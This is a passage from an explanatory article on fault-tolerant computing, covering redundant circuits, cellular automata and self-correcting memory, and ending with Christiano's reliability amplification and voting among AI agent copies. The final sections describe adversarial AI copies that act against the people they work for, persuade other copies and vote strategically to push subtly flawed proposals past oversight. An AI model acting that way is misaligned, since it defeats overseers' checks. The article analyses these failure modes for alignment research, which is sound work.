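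Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of these passed the initial tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a vote among three failed 131 times on average. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

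Those averages combine two very different kinds of group. For the overall average to be 131, the 5,452 groups that failed must have averaged about 416 failures each, which is nearly all of the 429 inputs on which any group could fail. A group was therefore usually either perfect on the million inputs or slightly worse than an average single program, depending on whether it contained two programs with the same fault. The choice of programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counted joint failures within each language separately and found between 424 and 426, so almost the same inputs caused joint failures in all three.

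Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought that ambiguity had played no part in the shared faults they found, and blamed misunderstandings of geometry and numerical precision. A clearer specification would help with ambiguity, but a programmer could still use it without knowing that comparing cosines is unsafe.

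### Faults chosen by an adversary

The failures considered so far happen by chance, even when they have a common cause. An adversary who knows the design can choose the gates whose failure does the most damage. A single fault can make the output of any ordinary one-output circuit wrong, since the adversary can choose the gate that produces the output. A theory of chosen faults must therefore either limit the adversary or require less of the circuit.

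In Gál's model, the gates are arranged in levels, with wires running only from one level to the next, and an adversary can corrupt a small fixed fraction of the gates on each level. The adversary cannot corrupt any gate on a level with only a few gates, because the fraction amounts to less than one gate. Gál acknowledges that this is similar to assuming a few perfectly reliable gates at the end.

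The circuit only has to compute a "loose" version of its function. Its output must be on whenever the function is on. It must be off whenever the function is off both for the actual input and for every input that differs from it in at most a fixed share of bits. Otherwise, either output is acceptable. For example, suppose the function is on when at least 500 of 1,000 input bits are on, and the share is 5%. The output must be on if 500 or more bits are on, and off if fewer than 450 are. If 450 to 499 are on, the output can be either.

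Gál proved that a circuit with on the order of n gates and depth of order log n can compute, in this loose sense, any function that depends only on how many of its n inputs are on. Both figures are within a constant factor of what perfect gates need to compute the function exactly. With random failures, computing such functions exactly takes on the order of n log n gates. The loose version needs fewer because the circuit does not have to read every input correctly.

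The construction is built from comparators, each made of an AND gate and an OR gate that share two input wires. If exactly one input is on, the OR output is on and the AND output is off, so the comparator sorts the two values. Networks of comparators with a small fixed depth can roughly separate the wires that are on from those that are off. If one input to a comparator is wrong, at most one output can be wrong. The number of wrong wires on a level is therefore at most the number on the previous level plus the number of corrupted gates.

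To test whether at least 500 of 1,000 inputs are on, the circuit would roughly sort the wires and keep a small group near the 500th position. If the count is clearly above or below the threshold, the great majority of this group carry the same value. Further comparators shrink the group while preserving that majority, until the circuit's levels are too small for the adversary to corrupt.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the function. A loose AND can still distinguish having all inputs on from having more than 5% off, which may be all that a user needs. The guarantee is empty for parity, because flipping any one input changes the parity. No combination of inputs is therefore surrounded only by combinations for which parity is off, so a circuit whose output is always on satisfies the definition.

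There is also no efficient general method for converting ordinary circuits into circuits of this kind if the adversary can corrupt inputs too, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Gál's proof starts with the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's n variables makes the formula true, which is a standard hard problem.

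1. Add a much larger number of dummy inputs, and define a function that is on only when the formula and all the dummy inputs are on.
2. Suppose that some setting turns the formula on. With all the dummies on, this setting differs from any other setting of the variables in at most n places, a tiny share of the total.
3. The adversary can disguise the good setting as any other by corrupting that many inputs. The converted circuit must still answer on, so it also answers on when it really receives the other setting.
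4. If no setting turns the formula on, the function is always off, and the circuit must answer off.

One run of the converted circuit on an arbitrary setting would therefore solve the hard problem. Redundancy can protect some functions against an adversary with little overhead, but the designer has to find a suitable construction for each class of functions.

### Gates that fail only partly

Exact answers become possible again if a faulty gate can do less harm. In *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* (1997), Kleitman, Leighton and Ma studied gates that output one of their own input values when faulty. They describe this fault as common in practice and similar to a short circuit between an input and the output.

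An example with AND gates shows why this helps. Suppose a circuit has to compute the AND of a and b, and an adversary can make any one gate faulty. Two gates each compute the AND of a and b, and a third takes the AND of their outputs. If a and b are both on, every wire is on, so a faulty gate can only output on. If either is off, a fault in one of the first two gates can turn its output on, but the other gate's output is still off, so the final result is off. If the last gate is faulty instead, both its inputs are off, so it can only output off.

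With faults of this kind, circuits can tolerate a given number k of worst-case faults anywhere, without perfect gates or a looser version of the function. This takes at least on the order of k log k / log log k gates, however powerful the gates are, so the number of gates per fault rises slowly with k. Kleitman, Leighton and Ma could not determine exactly how large the circuit must be, even for the AND of two values.

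The type of error also matters when faults are random. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) studied gates that add their inputs and turn on if the sum reaches a threshold. Replacing every gate with r copies gives each copy r times as many inputs and makes the gap between the sum and the threshold r times as large. Random noise added to the sum stays the same size, so enough copies can overcome noise of any strength. But if outputs flip, as in von Neumann's model, the number of wrong inputs grows along with the gap.

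Suppose an OR gate has k inputs, each carried by r wires, and each wire is wrong with probability ε. When all the inputs should be off, about εrk wires are wrong, and r/2 wrong wires are enough to turn the gate on by mistake. Adding copies therefore makes the gate less reliable once ε exceeds 1/(2k), which is 5% for ten inputs. Norton proved that replication works if ε is below 1/(2ek), where e is about 2.718. For ten inputs, that limit is about 1.8%.

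## What the constructions assume to be perfect

The theorems cover only random gate failures. They assume that the designer already has a correct circuit for the task, that its wiring contains no mistakes, that the inputs arrive intact, that every wire has one correct value from a known finite set, and that somebody can read the answer. Later researchers largely removed the assumption about wiring by adding hardware, time or complexity, and extended some of the results to wires with more than two possible values. Redundancy cannot remove the need for a correct design, because it copies any mistakes in the design too.

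### A correct design

In von Neumann's problem, the designer starts with a function to compute, a type of gate and the gate's error rate. His constructions take a network designed to compute the function with perfect gates and replace its parts with more robust ones. If the original network computes the wrong function, so does the robust version.

Suppose a designer builds the four-NAND circuit that tests whether a and b differ, but mistakenly connects gate 3 to a instead of b. With perfect gates, the circuit still gives the right answer for three of the four input combinations, but when a is off and b is on, the output is off instead of on. If each gate fails 0.5% of the time, random failures happen to correct this output in about 1.5% of runs. With multiplexing at 20,000 wires per bundle, the output bundle gives a clear but wrong "no", except with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

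Péter Gács, who did much of the work on wiring described below, distinguished faults from deviations. A fault occurs when a component breaks its rule. A deviation is a difference between the state of the real machine and the state that a faultless machine would have reached. His theorems limit deviations but do not cover whether the faultless machine was the right one to build. Voting among copies of a single design cannot correct its mistakes because every copy shares them, which is why N-version programming uses separately written programs.

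### Perfect wires and long wires

Von Neumann's construction assumes that wires deliver every signal instantly and without error. A small, constant error rate on the wires would do little harm, because the designer can add it to the gate's error rate. A NAND gate that fails 0.5% of the time, with two input wires that each fail 0.1% of the time, is no worse than a gate with perfect wires that fails 0.7% of the time, which multiplexing can tolerate.

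Some wires in von Neumann's construction must get longer as the machine grows. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, objected that the construction's intricate connections do not fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that von Neumann had to assume the whole pattern of connections was immune to errors. If each short segment of a wire flips the signal once in 10,000 uses, a wire of 1,000 segments delivers the wrong signal 9% of the time, and one of 10,000 segments does so 43% of the time.

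At practical sizes the shuffles do not need very long wires. A layer of 14,000 gates would fit into a cube about 24 gates wide, and doubling the bundle size makes the cube only 26% wider. But the theorem is supposed to hold for machines of any size, and at some size the wires become too unreliable.

A cellular automaton has no long wires. It is a grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states. At every tick of a clock, each cell uses the same rule to choose its new state, based only on its own state and those of its nearest neighbours. Von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the idea, and with a suitable rule even a single row of cells can carry out any computation. Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, pointed out that the rule is the only part of such a grid that faults must not change. A fault may put a cell into any wrong state, but at the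 next tick the cell follows the rule again.

### Toom's rule

In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Toom found rules that let an infinite two-dimensional grid remember one bit forever despite ongoing faults, if they are rare enough. In the best-known version, each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. To store "off", the user starts with every cell off.

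Suppose faults have turned on a 10 × 10 square of cells in a grid that should be off, and no new faults occur.

1. The cell in the square's north-east corner is on, but its northern and eastern neighbours are off, so it turns off.
2. The cells just west and just south of that corner now also have off neighbours to the north and east. Both turn off at the next step.
3. The edge of the square keeps retreating diagonally towards the south-west corner, and the last cell turns off at step 19.

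No cell outside the square turns on while the square shrinks, because at most one of the three states in its vote is on. A square of 100 × 100 cells disappears in 199 steps, so the time grows with the square's width, not its area. Large islands of errors therefore shrink as fast as small ones, and if faults are rare, errors disappear faster than new faults create them.

A vote that treats all directions alike does not have this property. If each cell takes the majority of itself and its four nearest neighbours, the same square never shrinks without further faults, because even a corner cell and two of its neighbours are on, which makes three out of five. Symmetric votes removed small islands in simulations by the physicist Charles Bennett, but a large island can grow if faults favour one state over the other.

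According to *Squeezing codes* (2025), Toom's rule and its close variants were long almost the only simple memories known to survive noise. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) reports others found by machine learning. It also proves that most asymmetric local majority votes work if all cells update together, so the particular triangle of cells in Toom's rule is not essential.

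### Computing in three dimensions

Toom's rule stores a bit but does not compute anything with it. Gács and Reif (1988), in *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array*, used a third dimension for the computation. They started with any one-dimensional cellular automaton and replaced each cell in the row with a whole plane of cells, all of which should have the same state. At every step, each cell does two things:

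1. It takes a majority vote within its own plane, among its neighbours to the north, south-west and south-east.
2. It applies the original automaton's rule to the corrected states at the same position in its own plane and the two adjacent planes.

Each plane serves as one of von Neumann's bundles, and Toom's rule serves as the restoring stage. The machine needs no shuffle because the rule removes errors even when they are adjacent.

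The computation takes no longer than the original. If the original row has K cells and runs for T steps, each plane needs roughly (log KT)² cells. For 1,000 cells and a million steps, that is around 900 cells per plane, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires cells to fail less than once in 10²⁸ updates, a limit that Gács and Reif called ridiculously small. Piotr Berman soon raised the limit to once in 10 million, and Bennett's experiments suggested that Toom's rule preserves stored information at error rates up to about 5%.

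The machine still needs a perfect clock, since all the cells in a plane must update at the same moment. Correcting an error is irreversible and so releases heat, and every cell in a solid block would need its own route for the heat to escape. Gács therefore concluded that an error-correcting machine that can grow without limit must be at most two-dimensional.

### Computing in a single row

Local voting fails in one dimension. If each cell in a row takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours, a single wrong cell is corrected, but an island of two or more adjacent wrong cells persists. At a fault rate of ε, such islands destroy the stored information after about 1/ε² steps, or a million steps when ε is 0.1%. Nearby cell states are not enough to determine which side of a long island's boundary is wrong, so the row has to carry information over long distances, and faults can corrupt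 that information too.

The positive rates conjecture held that no row of identical unreliable cells could store even one bit indefinitely. In 1976 Boris Tsirelson designed a row that could store a bit for a very long time, but it used three kinds of components, arranged in space and time according to a plan assumed to be immune to faults. Cellular automata were meant to remove the need for that assumption.

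Gács disproved the conjecture in 1986 by organising the cells into a hierarchy. Neighbouring cells form a colony, and each colony simulates one cell of a second, more reliable automaton. Every cell stores its address within the colony, its position in the colony's work cycle, and part of the colony's data, which includes three copies of the simulated cell's state. Gács, in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, outlined how a simple version of one level works:

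1. The colony takes a majority vote among its three copies.
2. It fetches the states that the two neighbouring colonies obtained from their own votes.
3. It computes the simulated cell's next state from all three and saves the result as one new copy.
4. It repeats the whole procedure twice to produce the other two copies.
5. At the end of the cycle, the new copies replace the old ones.

A single fault can corrupt at most one copy, and the vote in the next cycle corrects it. If a fault changes a cell's address or its position in the cycle, the cell can recover the right value from its neighbours. The simulated cell therefore fails only if at least two faults occur in the same cycle. If a cycle consists of 10,000 cell updates and each fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the simulated cell fails with probability about (10,000 × 10⁻¹⁰)², or 10⁻¹².

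Colonies then form larger colonies, which simulate the cells of a third automaton, and so on. Only the lowest level is hardware. With the same cycle length at every level, the failure probability falls to 10⁻¹⁶, then 10⁻²⁴, then 10⁻⁴⁰. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) applies the same approach to a machine with one head that moves along a tape.

The main difficulty is protecting the hierarchy. Faults can erase the addresses and boundaries of many colonies at once, and the cells must rebuild them by following their fixed rule. In one dimension, they can repair a large damaged stretch only if the cells around it are still organised up to a comparable level. The two-dimensional machine in Gács's 1989 paper is simpler in this respect, because Toom's rule can restore addresses and clock values while the hierarchy protects the data.

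The table compares the resources that the three machines use. The logarithm is of the original computation's size, which is the number of cells times the number of steps.

| Dimensions | Increase in cells | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about the square of the logarithm | none |
| 2 | a constant factor | about the square of the logarithm |
| 1 | a power of the logarithm | a power of the logarithm |

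The one-dimensional machine of 1986 needed a common clock and an initial state that already contained every level of the hierarchy. Gács later removed the clock and showed that a row storing a fixed amount of information can start with all its cells in the same state. Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami partially simulated the design in *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024). They describe the design as stable against any amount of noise, which is too strong, because the theorem requires the error rate to be below a small fixed bound.

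All of these machines need cells that never permanently stop following their rule. This is hard to achieve if each cell is a small network of transistors, because one fault will probably leave the network in a condition that is not a valid cell state. Gács therefore suggested imagining a "computing crystal" whose rule is a law of physics, and regarded his constructions as existence proofs.

### Memory that refreshes itself

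A computer also has to keep some information unchanged while it works on something else. Extra copies help very little if they are not corrected along the way. If each copy of a bit flips with probability 0.1% at every step, a majority vote among 1,000 copies is wrong 16% of the time after about 1,730 steps. With a million copies, the vote reaches the same error rate after about 3,450 steps, so a thousand times as many copies only doubles the storage time. Running two complete computers and comparing them occasionally does not work either, because in a long computation both will probably have made errors before the comparison. The machine has to correct stored information continually, with gates that also fail.

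Taylor studied such memories in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968). He used low-density parity-check codes, which the information theorist Robert Gallager had invented. Such a code adds extra bits to the data so that many small groups of stored bits each contain an even number of 1s. A flipped bit makes the count odd in every group it belongs to, so a few gates can locate the error and flip the bit back. Each bit belongs to only a few groups, so the hardware per bit does not grow with the size of the memory.

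According to Gács's summary, Taylor's memory stores K bits using a number of unreliable parts proportional to K, for a time that grows as a power of K. Kuznetsov, using an idea of Pinsker's, extended the storage time to an exponential function of the memory's size. The storage time cannot grow faster than that, because all n elements of a memory will eventually flip in the same step, and the expected wait for this is exponential in n. Storage therefore needs only a constant factor of redundancy, while computing functions such as parity needs a logarithmic factor. But these memories require the same kind of intricate wiring as multiplexing.

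### Correct inputs and a reliable reader

Von Neumann's triplicated machine feeds the same data to all its copies, so if an input bit is wrong, every copy receives the wrong bit. If a clerk or a sensor records each of 100 bits incorrectly 0.1% of the time, the parity of the recorded bits differs from the true parity 9% of the time, however many gates the machine has. Reading each bit through more wires does not help, because the mistake happened before the bit reached them.

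Even a correct input has to enter the machine in redundant form, or faults will destroy part of it in the first step. Gács's theorems therefore assume that an outside observer encodes the input and decodes the output without error. The theorems would mean little if the observer could do the computation while encoding or decoding, so Gács used a code that depends on the size of the computation but not on its content. Decoding reverses encoding, and both are fast. A second computation can use the encoded output of the first directly, so the machine needs a reliable reader only after the last computation.

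Reading the output is usually easy. In the three-dimensional machine, the reader can look at almost any cell in a plane, and with multiplexing, the reader counts the wires that are on. But if unreliable gates did this final reading, the result would be wrong at least as often as the last gate fails.

### One correct value from a known set

A restoring stage can correct a bundle only because the designer has chosen in advance which levels count as valid. For example, if 70% of a bundle's wires are on, one of von Neumann's multi-level stages, with levels at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, would raise that share to 75%. This corrects an error if the true value is 75%, but introduces one if the true value is 70%.

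Tan and colleagues, who used a third value to signal errors, also studied formulas in which each wire can carry any of q values, all of them possible answers. They replaced the majority gate with a plurality gate, which outputs the most common input value and breaks ties in favour of the earliest input. As before, they assumed that a failing gate outputs each wrong value equally often.

If gates have many inputs, a larger set of values lets voting tolerate more errors. Suppose there are ten values and each input is correct 20% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong values, each of those appears about 9% of the time, so the correct value wins a large enough vote. Tan and colleagues proved that, for q values, the tolerable error rate approaches (q − 1)/q as the number of inputs per gate grows, which is 50% for two values and 90% for ten.

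Gates with three inputs lose this advantage. When q is a prime number, Tan and colleagues proved that such gates can compute any function reliably if

ε < (q − 1) / (q(q + 1)).

This limit is 16.7% for two or three values, 13.3% for five, and 0.1% for 1,009. When a signal is barely better than a random guess, three inputs from a large set almost never agree, so the gate usually passes on its first input. Voting can still preserve a signal at error rates of up to (q − 1)/(5q − 4), which is almost 20% for large q, but near that maximum the signal must start out fairly accurate.

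The results for many inputs also depend on errors being scattered across different wrong values. If a share c of all errors produces the same wrong value, the limit becomes 1/(1 + c). With ten values, the limit is 90% when errors are spread evenly and 50% when they all produce the same wrong value. In the latter case, adding more values does not raise the limit.

Answers in ordinary language fit this model poorly. A plurality gate checks whether values are identical, so three correct answers in different words would count as a three-way tie. A text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, and nobody can list in advance which are correct. Errors in language are also unevenly spread, since a plausible mistake is much more likely than a random string of words. The model fits best when a question has a short, fixed list of possible answers and exactly one is right.

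## Reliability amplification: voting among AI agents

In October 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a form of redundant computation for AI agents, which rarely choose from a short list of answers with only one correct. His goal, which he called reliability amplification, was to make agents more reliable by having three copies discuss what to do, each propose an action, and vote. Voting can make a small chance of bad behaviour much smaller if the copies behave badly independently of each other and the well-behaved copies nearly always recognise each other's proposals. Copies of one trained model may not meet either condition, and by 2018 Christiano was looking mainly to other methods.

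### Capability amplification and distillation

Christiano wanted to train AI systems for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge by themselves. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) describes the first half of his plan, which is to use a weak agent A to build a better agent A⁺, which may be far slower. In his example, someone wants to know whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and A cannot answer directly. A person can ask A how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the calls to A together make up A⁺.

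For the general problem, Christiano gave A⁺ a day to run and assumed that A takes one second. One person could then make up to 86,400 calls to A in sequence, and the copies of A could call further copies.

Distillation trains a new, fast agent to reproduce what A⁺ does slowly. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the plan, writes one round as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

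where H is a human who directs many copies of the current agent. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* also stresses that a human takes part in every round. Without distillation, the cost would grow exponentially. If each round uses 100 calls to the agent from the round before, three rounds take a million calls to the original agent. With distillation, the third round takes 100 calls to an agent that is already fast. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, presented the method as iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

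### How bad calls accumulate

As in a circuit without redundancy, one bad call can spoil the result of many. If ten calls each go wrong 1% of the time, and any one bad call spoils the result, the result is bad almost 10% of the time. Distillation then trains the next agent to imitate this system, including its bad behaviour, so the next round starts with a failure rate of nearly 10% instead of 1%.

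With 100 calls per round, even an agent that behaves badly once in a trillion calls soon becomes dangerous. Its rate of bad behavior rises to one in 10 billion after one round, 1% after five and 63% after six.

Bad behaviour has a narrower meaning here than an error does in von Neumann's theory. Christiano wanted to prevent agents from deliberately acting against the people they work for, not from making honest mistakes. In his example, he cooperates faithfully with his colleagues, except that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. Reliability amplification should combine copies of him into a group that has this urge on only one day in a billion.

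The training method partly determines how fast bad behaviour accumulates. An agent trained by imitation learns to reproduce its overseer's rare bad acts, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns to get high scores from the overseer. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the overseer mistakenly gives a terrible action a 1 in 1% of cases and a 0 otherwise. The action's average score is 0.01, so the agent should learn to avoid it. Christiano regarded this as built-in reliability amplification. But training is never perfect, and if it leaves the agent with some chance of a bad decision, the next round of calls multiplies that chance.

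### Three copies and a vote

Christiano starts with an agent A, which is formally a probability distribution over policies (rules that choose an action for every input). A is "ε-close" to benign, meaning that some benign distribution gives every set of policies a probability within ε of the one A gives it. He simplifies this to a mixture in which each copy drawn from A follows an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The task is to use copies of A to build a similarly capable agent that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε.

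For a single decision, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three copies from A.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Let each copy approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Take the action with the most approvals, and break ties at random.

If all three copies are benign, the action is benign too. Two or more are adversaries with probability about 3ε², and Christiano counts those cases as failures. The scheme's value depends on the remaining case, exactly one adversary, which has probability about 3ε.

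If the two benign copies approve each other's proposals and reject the adversary's, each benign proposal gets at least two approvals and the adversary's gets only its own, so the adversary loses and the overall error rate falls to about 3ε². But if the copies picked one of the three proposals at random, they would pick the adversary's a third of the time. Since 3ε × 1/3 = ε, the procedure would not reduce the error rate. Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal in his Alignment Newsletter, concluded that the benign copies have to win more than two-thirds of these votes.

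More generally, if a lone adversary wins a share w of its votes, the new error rate is about 3wε, plus 3ε² from lost cases. For small ε, voting cuts the error rate by a factor of about 3.3 if the adversary wins 10% of the time, and about 33 if it wins 1% of the time. Going from one bad day in a million to one in a billion, as in Christiano's example, requires that the adversary win fewer than one vote in 3,000.

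Christiano added the vote to the code for his wider training scheme, ALBA, where it ran just before the capability step. He then moved the issue from his list of things that "will fail" to one of things that need improvement.

### Decisions that belong to a plan

Voting is harder to apply to long tasks than to single decisions. Suppose the copies have to design a building over a week. Each benign copy may start with a different vision, and its first action makes sense only as part of that vision. Once the group chooses one copy's action, the group depends on that copy for the rest of the week, because the other two lack the vision to continue its work. If the chosen copy later goes bad, the others cannot replace it, so the chance of failure is again about ε.

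Christiano's remedy is a shared "consensus" state. For any private plan one copy could devise, the copies together must be able to develop a plan that serves the same purpose and that all of them can follow. It would also be enough for any two copies to share such a plan, provided the third could judge between them if one later failed.

Redundant hardware can use majority voting because all its copies should hold the same value. If three AI agents each produce a different design for a building, there is no majority, and combining the designs word by word would produce nonsense.

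### What redundant gates do not need

Christiano acknowledged that the problem, as stated, would be impossible to solve if formalised. His definition requires most copies to be benign but doesn't require benign copies to recognise each other. In his example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agent picks among all 100 at random. If copies with good answers have no way to agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest. Three copies give three different answers 97% of the time, and any voting rule that treats the answers alike chooses the bad one 1% of the time, however many copies vote. Plurality gates are most useful in the opposite situation, where the correct value is always the same and the errors are scattered.

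Agents therefore have to be better than chance at recognising good actions, including actions they would not have proposed. This seems plausible for many tasks, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. It is least plausible when a harmful action looks harmless, and an adversary has a strong incentive to propose such actions.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because an adversarial copy takes part in the discussion and can persuade the others, which a faulty gate cannot do. Christiano imagined an agent that is usually a friendly human and occasionally a malicious superintelligence. In a group of two humans and one superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far too much influence, and he doubted that any scheme could work. If a single adversary always gets its way, voting among three copies raises the error rate from ε to about 3ε, because at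 least one copy is an adversary about that often.

An adversary can do damage even if its own proposal never wins. It can decide the vote by giving one of the two benign proposals a third approval. Suppose each benign proposal has a 1% chance of containing a subtle flaw that only the adversary can see. The adversary can pick a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which raises the chance of a flawed result to almost 2%. Benign copies of equal ability could see the flaw too and approve only the better proposal, which would win by two votes to one.

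Finally, a gate works just as well when it is duplicated, but agents in a group spend part of their time debating and criticising proposals, so each has less time to think about its own action. Redundancy therefore uses more computation and also makes each agent less capable, and Christiano did not know whether anything could offset that loss.

### The break-even point

Capability amplification makes an agent more capable but less reliable, and voting has the opposite effect. Whether combining them can improve both capability and reliability depends on how rare bad behaviour is at the start.

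An idealised calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose a capability step makes 100 calls, any of which can spoil the result, and three copies of the resulting system then vote. Suppose also that copies go bad independently, that benign copies always recognise each other's proposals, and that distillation adds no errors. An error rate of ε rises to about 100ε, and the vote reduces this to

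3 × (100ε)² = 30,000ε².

The result is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/30,000, or about 0.0033%. An agent that starts at 0.001% improves to 0.0003% after one round and 0.000027% after two, improving by a larger factor each round. An agent that starts at 0.01% gets worse, rising to 0.03%, 0.25% and then 12% over three rounds.

If the agents vote before the capability step, as in Christiano's code, ε becomes 3ε² after the vote and 300ε² after the capability step. The first agent then needs an error rate of only 1/300 or less. Over many rounds, both procedures alternate the same two steps. The limits differ because this one applies to the error rate after the 100 calls and the other to the rate before them.

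One capability step may not make up for the capability lost in a vote, so Christiano allowed for several steps per vote. He argued that the cycle still works if ε is small enough, because the number of steps needed does not depend on ε, while the benefit of squaring grows as ε shrinks. But the limit on ε becomes extremely strict. With two steps of 100 calls each between votes, ε must be below one in 300 million, and with three, below one in 3 trillion.

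Christiano noted that the human and the learning procedure also limit how reliable the result can be. If distillation adds bad behaviour at a rate d in every round, the error rate after a round is 30,000ε² + d. This rate can settle only if d is at most 1/120,000. When d is one in a million, it settles about 3% above d. When d is one in 100,000, a designer would see little sign of trouble in the first 12 rounds, when the error rate stays below 0.01%, but it reaches 1% after 15 rounds and 72% after 16.

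All of these figures assume that voting squares the error rate, which Christiano regarded as the best case. He thought a vote was more likely to divide it by some constant factor R, because benign agents will sometimes fail to agree or to detect a bad proposal. Let Δ be the capability that one vote costs. Let Δ′ be the capability that one amplification step adds, and R′ the factor by which that step multiplies the error rate. His condition for progress is

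Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Canceling the errors from one capability step takes log R′/log R votes. The condition follows from requiring that those votes together lose less capability than the step gains. If a step makes 100 calls and each vote divides the error rate by 10, every step needs two votes, so each vote must lose less than half the capability the step gains. If a lone adversary wins 10% of its votes, R is about 3.3 and each step needs about four votes. Nesting four votes without distillation in between takes 81 copies of the whole system.

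Unlike the limit of 1/30,000, this condition does not depend on ε, so making the starting error rarer does not make the condition easier to satisfy. Christiano considered it plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". Nobody has measured R or Δ for agents that try to deceive each other over many rounds of amplification, so we cannot yet use the condition to predict whether the plan would work.

### Where the bad behaviour comes from

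Shah found the failure model odd. In Christiano's mixture, a copy is either benign on every input or adversarial, and the chance of drawing an adversary does not depend on the question. Shah expected particular inputs to cause an agent to misbehave. If a question makes most copies misbehave, voting increases the chance of a bad answer. Christiano assigns such questions to a separate problem, security amplification. But with those questions set aside, Shah could not see why a benign agent would still have any chance of failing.

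Christiano gave a partial answer in another discussion in 2018. He expected randomness inside a trained model to give it some probability of behaving badly on any input, so designers would probably need some kind of ensemble anyway. This reasonably describes language models that choose their words partly at random, since an unlikely early choice can change the rest of the answer. But this argument does not show that such accidents cause most of the dangerous behaviour.

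Another reader objected that the scheme relies on independent results, so combining three identical agents would be useless. Christiano agreed that the scheme needs this assumption and pointed to his requirement that a benign policy be benign on all inputs.

His mixture can describe two situations. If every call draws a new policy, two good copies can outvote a bad one. But if the draw happens only once, when training produces either a benign model or a malign one, all the copies are good or bad together, and voting changes nothing. The designer would then need separately trained models, which might still share flaws, as the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment did. Three copies of one model easily meet the requirement of equal abilities, but they also have the same training.

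If even 1% of the copies' bad behaviour has a common cause, the next capability step, which makes 100 calls, can undo everything the vote gains. A participant in the 2018 discussion thought correlated errors were more likely than scattered ones in practice, because a model with a mistaken view of the world will make many small decisions badly in the same way. One response is to combine safety techniques that fail under different conditions instead of adding more copies of the same agent.

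### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long criticism of Christiano's plan, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's central objection is that well-meaning agents can together carry out a computation that none of them understands, just as people can follow rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding Chinese. If the computation is directed at a harmful goal, the agents' good intentions have no effect on it.

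Christiano agreed that a system made of aligned parts is not automatically aligned, but replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures and that he hoped to combine agents without introducing any. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small steps, which Christiano wanted to settle by experiment. If Yudkowsky is right, a vote among three such systems would not help, because all three would have the same faulty design.

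Yudkowsky also asked how quickly alignment would degrade if each agent only approximately imitated the system before it. He thought a small loss of accuracy might remove the guarantee of good behaviour, and the next round would then imitate a system built from these imperfect agents. Christiano expected the imitations to be imperfect and make many mistakes, but hoped to train them so that becoming less competent would not make them malicious. In the idealised calculation above, d would then be close to zero for malicious behaviour, even if honest mistakes were common.

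That hope depends on other parts of the plan, including informed oversight, which means that the overseer can find out why an agent chose an action as well as what it did. Christiano wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. His replies therefore identify problems he would have to solve before errors stop compounding, but do not refute the worry that errors will compound.

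### The same premises in a circuit

The table compares what von Neumann's construction assumes about gates with what Christiano's scheme assumes about agents.

| Von Neumann's gates | Christiano's agents | What happens to the premise |
|---|---|---|
| A gate fails with probability at most ε on any input | A copy is an adversary with probability ε, whatever the input | Kept, by definition |
| Gates fail independently | Copies go bad independently | Kept, though copies share their training |
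| Every wire has one correct value | Benign copies can recognise good actions and agree on a plan | Replaced by a hope |
| The original network works if its gates do | Benign agents can be combined without creating harmful goals | Replaced by a hope |
| A failed gate only sends a wrong value | An adversary can argue and vote strategically, so abilities must be balanced | The new requirement has no counterpart |
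| The gates stay the same throughout | Every round trains a new agent with its own error rate | The new step has no counterpart |

The closest parallel among the earlier constructions is Gács's hierarchy of cellular automata, where the error rate at each level also comes from multiplying the previous level's rate by a constant and squaring the result, much like 3 × (100ε)². But Gács's higher levels still run on the original cells, so their error rates can be derived mathematically from the lowest level's. Distillation replaces the agents of one round with a newly trained model, and there is no theorem for deriving its error rate from theirs.

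AI developers can also accept far less overhead than von Neumann did. His example used 42,000 gates for each original one, whereas Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an alignment method, because less careful developers could build more capable systems for the same money. Distillation can keep the finished agent fast, but developers would still have to pay for the copies and the discussions during training. They therefore could not compensate for weak voting by adding thousands of voters.

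### Later changes to the plan

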